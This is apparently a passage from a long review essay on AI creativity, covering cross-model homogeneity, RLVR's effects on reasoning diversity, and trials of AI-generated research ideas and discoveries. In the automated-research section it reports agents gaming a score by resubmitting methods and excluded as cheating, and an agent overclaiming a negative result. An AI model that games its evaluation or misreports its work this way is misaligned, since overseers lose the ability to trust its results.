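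Asking a different model adds less variety than one might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and found that models repeated themselves and also gave answers similar to each other's. In one example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

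This similarity can carry over to the work of people who use a model. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories. Some writers worked alone, while others could first get one or several ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative and better written, and the writers who had scored lowest on the DAT gained the most. But the stories with AI ideas were more similar to each other.

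Each writer benefited from the model's help, but the collection of stories became less varied. This loss is hard to prevent because no writer has a reason to refuse the help. However, the experiment doesn't show that AI ideas reduce variety more than ideas from any other shared source. If all the writers had consulted the same human editor, their stories might also have become more alike.

### Three years of models

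All these studies describe models at one moment. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend. They took 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and gave each one two sets of prompts: ten objects from the AUT and 100 of the everyday requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of 1. The analysis then went as follows:

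1. An embedding program turned each answer into a list of numbers, as the DAT software does with single words. For the AUT, the researchers embedded the whole list of uses for an object as one text.
2. They put the 27 months in which the models came out into nine consecutive groups of three.
3. Within each group, they compared every pair of models from different developers. The distance between two answers to the same prompt was 1 minus the cosine between their embeddings, and they averaged this over all the prompts.
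4. They fitted a straight line, *d* = *α* + *βb*, where *d* is the average distance between two models and *b* is the number of the release group, from 1 to 9. A negative *β* means that models are becoming more alike.

To keep developers with many models from dominating the result, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each developer in each group. They then took the median slope.

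| | First group | Last group | Median slope per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| Everyday requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

The slope was negative in all 1,000 repetitions for both sets, but it was more than eight times as steep on the AUT as on everyday requests. Most of the fall on everyday requests came from 2025 onwards. The AUT result is more surprising because the prompts asked for original and unexpected uses.

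The 1,000 repetitions show that the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a developer, but they don't rule out other explanations. The first few groups, which contain few models, had the most influence on the line. Some models from 2023 may also have done the task badly. Confused answers are very different from good ones, so if later models stopped giving them, their answers would become both better and more similar.

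The length of the lists could also affect the distance between them. One embedding for a long list of uses for a shoe probably represents something like "things to do with shoes", so two such lists can look alike even if they share few ideas. If newer models write longer lists, the distance might fall for that reason alone. By default, the embedding program also cuts off everything after roughly the first 200 words. Patel and colleagues recommend checking the effect of length and adding other measures of similarity. They used only this program, and another might give a different slope.

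Collecting only one answer per prompt also makes it impossible to tell whether models are repeating themselves more or their ranges of ideas are becoming more alike. Suppose that two models in 2023 drew their answers from the same ten uses for a brick. Their answers would usually differ by chance. If both later gave only one of those uses, and it was the same one, their answers would always match, although neither had started giving uses that it didn't give before. Collecting many answers from each model would show whether either or both of these changes are happening.

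Patel and colleagues conclude that models are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks. That goes further than their measurements, which track how much the models' answers differ from one another. The distance between ten models would be close to zero if they all proposed the same brilliant new use for a brick, and large if they added random words to their answers, as with the random lists on the DAT. The results do suggest that someone who consults models from several companies gets less variety than in 2023.

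Wu, Black and others have linked homogeneity to the way developers train models, and training experiments are the best way to test that explanation.

### What the tests predict

Divergent thinking tests are popular partly because they are supposed to predict creativity in real life, but the link is modest. Haase and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies that found an average correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and other measures related to creativity, which accounts for about 7% (0.27²) of the differences between people. This correlation was stronger than for any other personal characteristic in the analysis, but it is too weak to identify exceptionally creative people.

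Even this modest link may not hold for models. The correlation was measured across people, who have similar brains and have read a tiny fraction of what a model has. If people who do well on the AUT also tend to have good ideas at work, some shared ability probably explains both. A model might instead do well because its training data contained the AUT and thousands of sample answers. When a model's training data are secret, Huang and colleagues therefore treat its advantage over people on the AUT as an upper limit on its real advantage.

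One way to find out is to see whether models that do well on one creative task also do well on others. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found some evidence that they do, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 both on the DAT and in writing poems, film synopses and very short stories. But they compared only three models on writing and scored it mostly by the distances between words, as in the DAT, so the shared scoring method could explain the agreement.

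Other evidence is less favourable. The Max Planck Society's *Creativity in Artificial Intelligence* describes research by Surabhi Nath, who found that models were less consistent than people across creative tasks. Huang and colleagues report that success on the AUT doesn't reliably predict how well a model writes stories or solves practical problems.

Zhuo's two tests give a further check with many more models. After adjusting for model size, Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's on the DAT but worse on film plots. Alibaba's Qwen models scored more than five points below OpenAI's on the DAT but slightly above them on plots. The plots were for real films, so some models may have memorized them. Even so, a model's DAT score seems to be a poor guide to its writing, and there is even less reason to expect it to predict whether the model could come up with a new scientific theory.

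## Training experiments on new strategies and lost variety

While models' mathematics scores rose, models from different developers also gave increasingly similar answers to open-ended questions. The same training could be partly responsible for both. Rewarding a model for correct answers makes it rely on the methods that work most often. That helps when a question has one right answer, but it may leave the model with fewer approaches to choose from.

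### How rewards change a model

RLVR repeats a short cycle over thousands of problems:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, often 8 or 16, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The training software adjusts the model's values to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

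Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so if every attempt fails, the third step has no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs a new way of reasoning on problems where every attempt fails.

The cycle can also eliminate methods that work. If a model uses one correct method in 30% of its attempts at a problem and another in 3%, a batch of eight attempts will include the first at least once 94% of the time and the second only 22% of the time. Most batches therefore reinforce only the first method, and the second tends to become even rarer. Both methods earn the same reward, so keeping the second does not increase the model's reward.

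### One attempt or a hundred

To see what training has added or removed, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 0.02 chance of solving each problem on each attempt. After training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The table shows the average over all problems.

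| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The trained model is better for getting one reliable answer, but the base model is better for someone who can run 200 attempts and recognise a correct one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

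Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. As further evidence, they found that on a set of competition problems, the base model solved at least once nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, suggesting it could have written them itself, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

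A base model may guess the right number if it gets enough attempts, so the researchers read its working for the 25 hardest school problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found the same crossing in programming, where guessing is much less likely to work because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

They also tried distillation, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. So the small model could learn more, but it got the new methods from the stronger model.

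### Longer training

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that the crossing occurs mainly in fields the base model already knows well, and that longer training can add new abilities in other fields. Their method penalises a model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, but periodically replaces that copy with a newer one. This is meant to keep the model exploring for much longer than usual.

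Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the resulting models question by question. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on *ProRL*. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve.

The effects varied by task. On hard puzzles about colouring networks, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL was right 28% of the time on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but within 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% of the puzzles and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, including a one-row version of the ARC puzzles, ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested.

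Luck accounts for some of these gains and losses. A question that a model solves once in 4,096 attempts on average will go unsolved in 37% of runs of 4,096 attempts, so two runs of the same model would produce different lists of solved questions. But luck alone should make gains and losses roughly equal, and the losses were more than three times as large as the gains.

Guessing is a more serious problem. After 8,192 attempts on a 2024 American mathematics competition, the starting model had solved 93.3% of the problems and the first ProRL model had solved 83.3%. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would almost certainly get any given problem right at least once in that many attempts. Models don't guess that randomly, but the starting model's answers vary more, which gives it more chances to be right by accident. Some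 of the ability that RLVR seems to destroy at very large numbers of attempts may therefore have been lucky guessing.

### Learning to combine two skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this uncertainty by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model could not know them from its earlier training. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "tihess" into "tihes" and then into "sehit".

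A small Llama model first learned what each function does on its own. During reinforcement learning, it then saw only the functions' names and received a reward for the right output. The researchers tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in any combination during reinforcement learning.

When the model practised only single functions, it reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. When the second stage included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never practised chains of either length. Training it to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, instead of using reinforcement learning, never raised accuracy on chains of three above 2.6%.

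In the pass@k results, the lead of the model trained partly on pairs of functions grew with more attempts, the reverse of the crossing. On chains of five functions, it led by 4 percentage points on one attempt and by about 25 after roughly a thousand. Its new skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of the game. That model's accuracy with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%.

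This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make familiar solutions more frequent. However, the first stage of training may have exaggerated the gain. It used more than 100,000 examples that each involved a single function, and afterwards the model often skipped the second function in a pair. An ordinary Llama model may already work through pairs from the inside out. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored a behavior that the first stage had suppressed. Testing the original model on pairs, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

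### When training adds abilities

Experiments in 2026 partly explain the conflicting results by showing that it matters a great deal whether the training problems require the new combination of skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. The smallest model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. For the largest model, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practising the separate skills did not reliably help with combining them.

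The difficulty of the problems matters too. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training only on problems with no successes raised the pass@256 score above the base model's. Training on easier groups could lower the score, and the easiest group could lower it the most. A model may still be able to solve a problem after eight failures, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 92% of the time. The best training problems may be those that a model solves very rarely.

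This might also explain why *Select and Improve* (2026) appears to contradict Yuan's result. In that paper, a model that could do each step separately gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems unless it had first been shown worked examples of two-part chains. But Yuan and colleagues started their reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model could sometimes get right by itself. A model that starts with chains of three to five may never produce a correct answer to reinforce. Repeating the *Select and Improve* experiment with reinforcement learning on two-part chains would test this explanation.

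Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that models could learn new combinations. They trained models on Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, and trees with shapes they had never seen. They remained weak on trees with most of the calculation on the right-hand side, so they hadn't learned a fully general method.

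Researchers interpret similar results differently. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as the model getting better at using abilities it already had. That fits most of the problems, but the rise in pass@256 means the model also solved some that the earlier version had failed in all 256 attempts.

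Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question either. Bangera and Gupta trained simple programs to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and the programs worked about equally well at every stage of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, found 13 internal features that were associated with reasoning at the end of training but not at the start. It interprets them as built from scratch by training. But the features could have been present from the start and too weak to detect, just as a solution can be too rare to appear in 256 attempts.

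I think RLVR can add abilities when the model already has the component skills, the problems require it to combine them, and it occasionally succeeds by chance. Ordinary training on familiar mathematics usually meets the first condition but often not the other two. The abilities added in these experiments are all new combinations of old steps, so they don't contradict Gangloff's claim that current systems can't introduce new kinds of object.

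### Practising one method and needing another

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) based the mathematics tests in *OMEGA* on Boden's kinds of creativity. They trained small Qwen models on about 1,000 problems at a time, then tested whether the models could go beyond the training problems.

Exploratory tests used harder problems of the same type. In logic puzzles, where the untrained model scored about 30%, training raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on problems as hard as those in training and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on easy problems about greatest common divisors raised the score at the next level of difficulty from 6% to 10%, but the score two levels further on stayed at 3%.

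Compositional tests required models to combine two skills they had practised separately. For example, a model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4, which is *x*² + 1. The models improved a lot at the separate skills but much less at combining them. This fits Yuan's results, because the training never required them to combine skills.

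Transformative tests looked like the training problems but needed a different method. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter strings it can make from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s. It can do this case by case, according to how often *c* appears. In the test, it counts the strings of length *n* it can make from *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases would now take a long time, but the model can instead subtract the impossible strings from the total. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ strings, and only the three that repeat a single letter *n* times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 when *n* is 5.

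On most of the transformative tests, the models scored near zero both before and after training. On one test, about the rank of a matrix, the untrained model had done unusually well, and training lowered its score. This suggests that practising one method can displace a better one. Similarly, in Abraham Luchins's water-jug experiments, published in 1942, people who had practised a long method often kept using it when a much shorter one would have worked.

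This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to change its method. The training rewarded only the familiar method, the models had seven billion parameters, and 1,000 problems is very little practice. "Transformative" also has a weaker meaning here than it does for Boden. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, so a model that thought of it would be choosing a different technique, not changing the rules of mathematics.

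### Planning the punchline

Some originality may be lost earlier, when a base model learns to predict one piece of text at a time. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give this joke as an example: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever wrote the joke had to think of it first, because it connects shoes with spies.

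They turned this into a task about invented families. Each parent has several children, and the model learns from examples that list two children followed by their parent. It must then write new examples. To do this reliably, it has to choose a parent before naming the children, even though the parent comes last. The score is the share of its answers that are valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 700 are valid, but 400 of those are copied from its training data. If the remaining 300 include only 200 different answers, it scores 0.20.

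Ordinary training seems badly suited to this because the model always sees the correct earlier words while it learns the next one. Once it has seen both children, it can look up their parent, so it gets little practice in choosing the parent first. The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods that make a model learn several words together. In teacherless training, the model predicts the whole answer without seeing its correct beginning. Diffusion models start with noise or blanks and gradually fill in the whole answer. On these tasks, both methods produced more original answers than ordinary training and copied less from the training data.

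Adding randomness before the model starts writing also helped. Nagarajan and colleagues put a random string in front of each training example and used new random strings when testing the model. It then produced varied answers even when it always chose the most likely next word, and did about as well as models that chose their words partly at random. This may be because each string leads the model to a different plan.

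These experiments are evidence of inefficient learning. The researchers say that next-word training produces mediocre results on these tasks but doesn't fail completely. The tasks also require the model to plan without writing anything down. A reasoning model could write "sneakers" in its working and then build the question around it, which would remove much of the difficulty.

### The taste of human raters

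RLVR can explain why models lose alternative ways to solve a problem. It is less clear whether RLVR also makes their stories or suggested uses for a brick more alike, because pass@k measures how many problems a model solves, not how varied its ideas are. *PRISM* (2026) nevertheless describes both losses of variety as forms of the same collapse, in which a model repeats the same few answers to open questions and the same few solutions to closed ones.

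For open questions, training that rewards the answers human raters prefer may be a more direct cause of lost variety. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the raters' taste causes some of this loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that raters systematically prefer familiar, typical text to more novel alternatives.

Even a modest preference for familiarity can have a large effect. Suppose a base model knows three equally funny jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If raters ignored familiarity, their ratings would give no reason to change these proportions. Now suppose raters favour the familiar jokes, so that training cubes each joke's probability and then rescales the three to add up to 1. The model now tells the first joke 78% of the time, the second 17% and the third 5%.

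If this explanation is right, developers can't solve the problem just by improving the training algorithm, because the bias is already in the ratings. But raters' taste can't be the only cause of narrowing, because RLVR, which uses no raters, also makes models repeat their solutions.

The less common jokes are still in the model, so a different prompt might bring them out. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The list has to include jokes other than the most likely one, which is always the same. The user or a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

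In a later test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities adds little. It compared verbalized sampling with asking a model for all the answers it could give, and measured what share of the possible answers the model produced. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked for all the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list, which keeps earlier answers in the model's context so that it can avoid repeating them.

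That test measured whether models could list known answers, so it doesn't show that either prompt makes ideas more original. A list also adds more variety for each user than across users. If a thousand people ask for five jokes about coffee, they may all get much the same five.

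## Research ideas and discoveries outside mathematics

Researchers have also asked models to propose scientific projects. Experts can judge whether a proposal is new and promising, and somebody can then carry it out to see whether it works. Most trials so far have been in AI research, where an experiment usually needs only a computer.

### Proposals on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in language technology. Forty-nine wrote one proposal each, 79 reviewed proposals, and 24 did both. Every proposal had to describe a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or false statements. The writers had ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five.

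The researchers built the competing AI system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and compared the rest in pairs to find the best. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, another sign of homogeneity. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style so reviewers couldn't recognise the human ones by their tone.

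On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The difference remained however the researchers grouped the scores. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be chance, and the overall scores were almost the same, at 4.85 for the AI proposals and 4.68 for the human ones.

The human writers were probably not at their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Each also submitted just one idea, while the AI system's entries were the winners from about 200. The reviewers didn't agree much. When the researchers split them into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on which ideas belonged near the top and bottom, compared with 50% expected by chance. A score for any single idea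 therefore means little, though an average over hundreds of reviews can still show a real difference.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up by having 43 researchers carry out some of these ideas. The researchers chose topics they knew, and each received an idea at random without being told whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and were not allowed to change the basic method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

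| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas' earlier lead was misleading, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

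One reason for the fall is that reviewers have to guess whether a proposal will work, and they often gave it the benefit of the doubt. One reviewer wrote that an AI proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. When researchers ran the experiments, some of the methods added very little. "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for instance, did not do much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

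The finished projects also revealed practical problems that were not apparent in the proposals, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with existing methods. Some AI proposals called for more work than anyone could finish in three months. One called for recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that this made the results hard to trust. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but the main result stayed the same when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

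The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea can't change whether somebody else had it first. Reviewers may have marked disappointing projects down on every measure. Or they may have seen from the finished work that a method with an impressive name was actually a familiar one. The human ideas give some support to the second explanation, since their overall score fell while their novelty score stayed the same.

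People working on human ideas spent 113 hours on average and people working on AI ideas spent 94, which might have made the AI projects look worse. But the AI projects may have taken less time because there was less to do once a method had failed, and reviewers found the work equally faithful to the original idea in both groups. Both trials used only ideas about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a model released in June 2024, so the trials can't show how good the ideas of the leading models of 2026 are. They do show that experts can be badly wrong about a proposal. Scores given before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly related, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting on paper tended to be among the less exciting in practice.

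### Old methods under new names

Some of the AI proposals were less novel than the reviewers had thought. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi had used the system from the 2024 trial to generate 36 of these, all new proposals on topics the experts knew well. The rest were four sample proposals from that trial and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete research papers.

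The experts compared each proposed method with earlier work and scored the overlap from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). When a document received a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. These authors confirmed that seven documents were direct copies and five were uncredited mixtures of two or three earlier methods, together 24% of the total. The figure rises to 36% with six more documents for which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the earlier papers' authors.

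One of the confirmed copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a sample proposal from the 2024 trial. It estimates a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how similar the answers are. A 2023 paper had already done this. It recorded the similarities in a "weighted adjacency matrix", a standard mathematical term, which the proposal called a "resonance graph".

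The AI system searched for papers similar to each proposal and discarded the proposal if it found a match, but this check removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks on 480 proposals that a model had deliberately copied from known papers and reworded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when it was given the original paper, but only 51% when it had to find the paper itself. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 it was tried on. The hard part is therefore finding the source, and the human experts had an advantage because they already knew their field.

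The study has no human comparison group. Published researchers also reinvent or borrow methods, and experts told to assume plagiarism would surely have found some overlap in human proposals too. Without a human rate for comparison, the 24% figure shows that apparent originality is unreliable, but not that models are less original than people.

The kind of overlap the experts found also matters, because a mixture of earlier methods might contain a new idea, while a direct copy doesn't. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, while others linked similar blood properties to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts that no publication had directly connected fish oil with the syndrome. Swanson's hypothesis was new, although everything in it came from other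 people's papers. The five uncredited mixtures should have named their sources, but omitting them doesn't by itself make the mixtures uncreative.

### Whole projects without a score

By 2026, researchers could test agents on an entire research project. Agents are models that run programs and use other software over many steps. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent each team's research question, without the paper or its findings. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not have seen them in its training data. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

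One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

Both papers were clear rejections. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the data-detection paper got 1. Yet the agents did all the engineering themselves, including reviewing the literature, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

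The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on data detection tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach or testing the first six properly, it wrote a paper arguing that the signal it was looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

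Both agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and scaling back their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, though some of them think it was poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into one approach. The personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark on any criterion, which suggests that its problem was not simply a lack of novelty. The agents seem to have lacked the judgement to tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good idea. Gowers found a similar weakness in AI systems' mathematics.

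The evidence comes from only two projects, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the main researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used its whole budget in about two days and found a more realistic dataset. They have not yet published results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

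### Whole projects with a score

Agents did much better in a trial where they could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results.

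Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed on each of three to five tests. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a single test without improvement gave the method a score of zero overall. A method also scored zero if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

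For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented. On all seven problems, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the check on general abilities, and a researcher who saw that result would have changed something. The AI result for each problem was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the highest of many imprecise scores is usually partly due to luck.

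Each problem had about 150 AI ideas but only about four human ones. If every score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the best of the 154 methods would be an AI method 97% of the time, and the AI side would win all seven problems about 80% of the time. The seven wins are therefore very weak evidence that a typical AI idea is better than a typical human one. They do show the value of being able to try 150 ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers were paid $150.

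Other checks suggest that the improvements were real. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, most often because an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

The methods were mostly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate novelty. The winning AI methods for two of the problems scored 39 and 42, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In extra runs that rejected any idea the language model rated as too familiar, the winners scored 64 and 66. In a separate test of behaviour in conversation, the more novel method did much better on one of the two problems and worse on the other.

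The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that only Chen's agents had an automatic score. They could use it to see when an approach had failed and when a small change had helped, while Kirgis's agents had to judge this for themselves. Both trials used the same model, so a difference in the model's knowledge can't explain the results. The tasks differed in other ways too, so a better test would give agents the same research question with and without an automatic score.

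### An enzyme system and a theory of gravity

Trials can control who supplies the idea, but reports of actual discoveries usually can't. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

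If the group's account is right, the central idea may have reached Claude in a prompt. Claude could still have made a real contribution by noticing something in the findings that the group had missed, or by suggesting what the enzymes do. It could also have reworded the group's own conclusion, as in the "resonance graph" proposal. A laboratory can test whether the enzymes work as described, but that wouldn't show who had the idea first. Only a dated record of what the group told Claude, and what Claude added, could settle that. No independent review of such a record seems to have appeared, so the credit is still in dispute.

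In the other case, the model's contribution is just as unclear, though nobody has accused it of taking an idea. On 25 November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that it came out of months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have wanted such a theory for about a century, because general relativity and quantum theory are both extremely successful but inconsistent with each other.

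Months of close work could mean that Astra proposed the theory's central principle, or that it did the calculations for a principle Chandrasekaran already had. The difference is like that between Einstein, who thought of the equivalence principle, and Grossmann, who helped him with the mathematics. If Astra proposed the principle and the theory is good, this would seriously challenge Zahavy's claim that language models can't make Einstein's jump.

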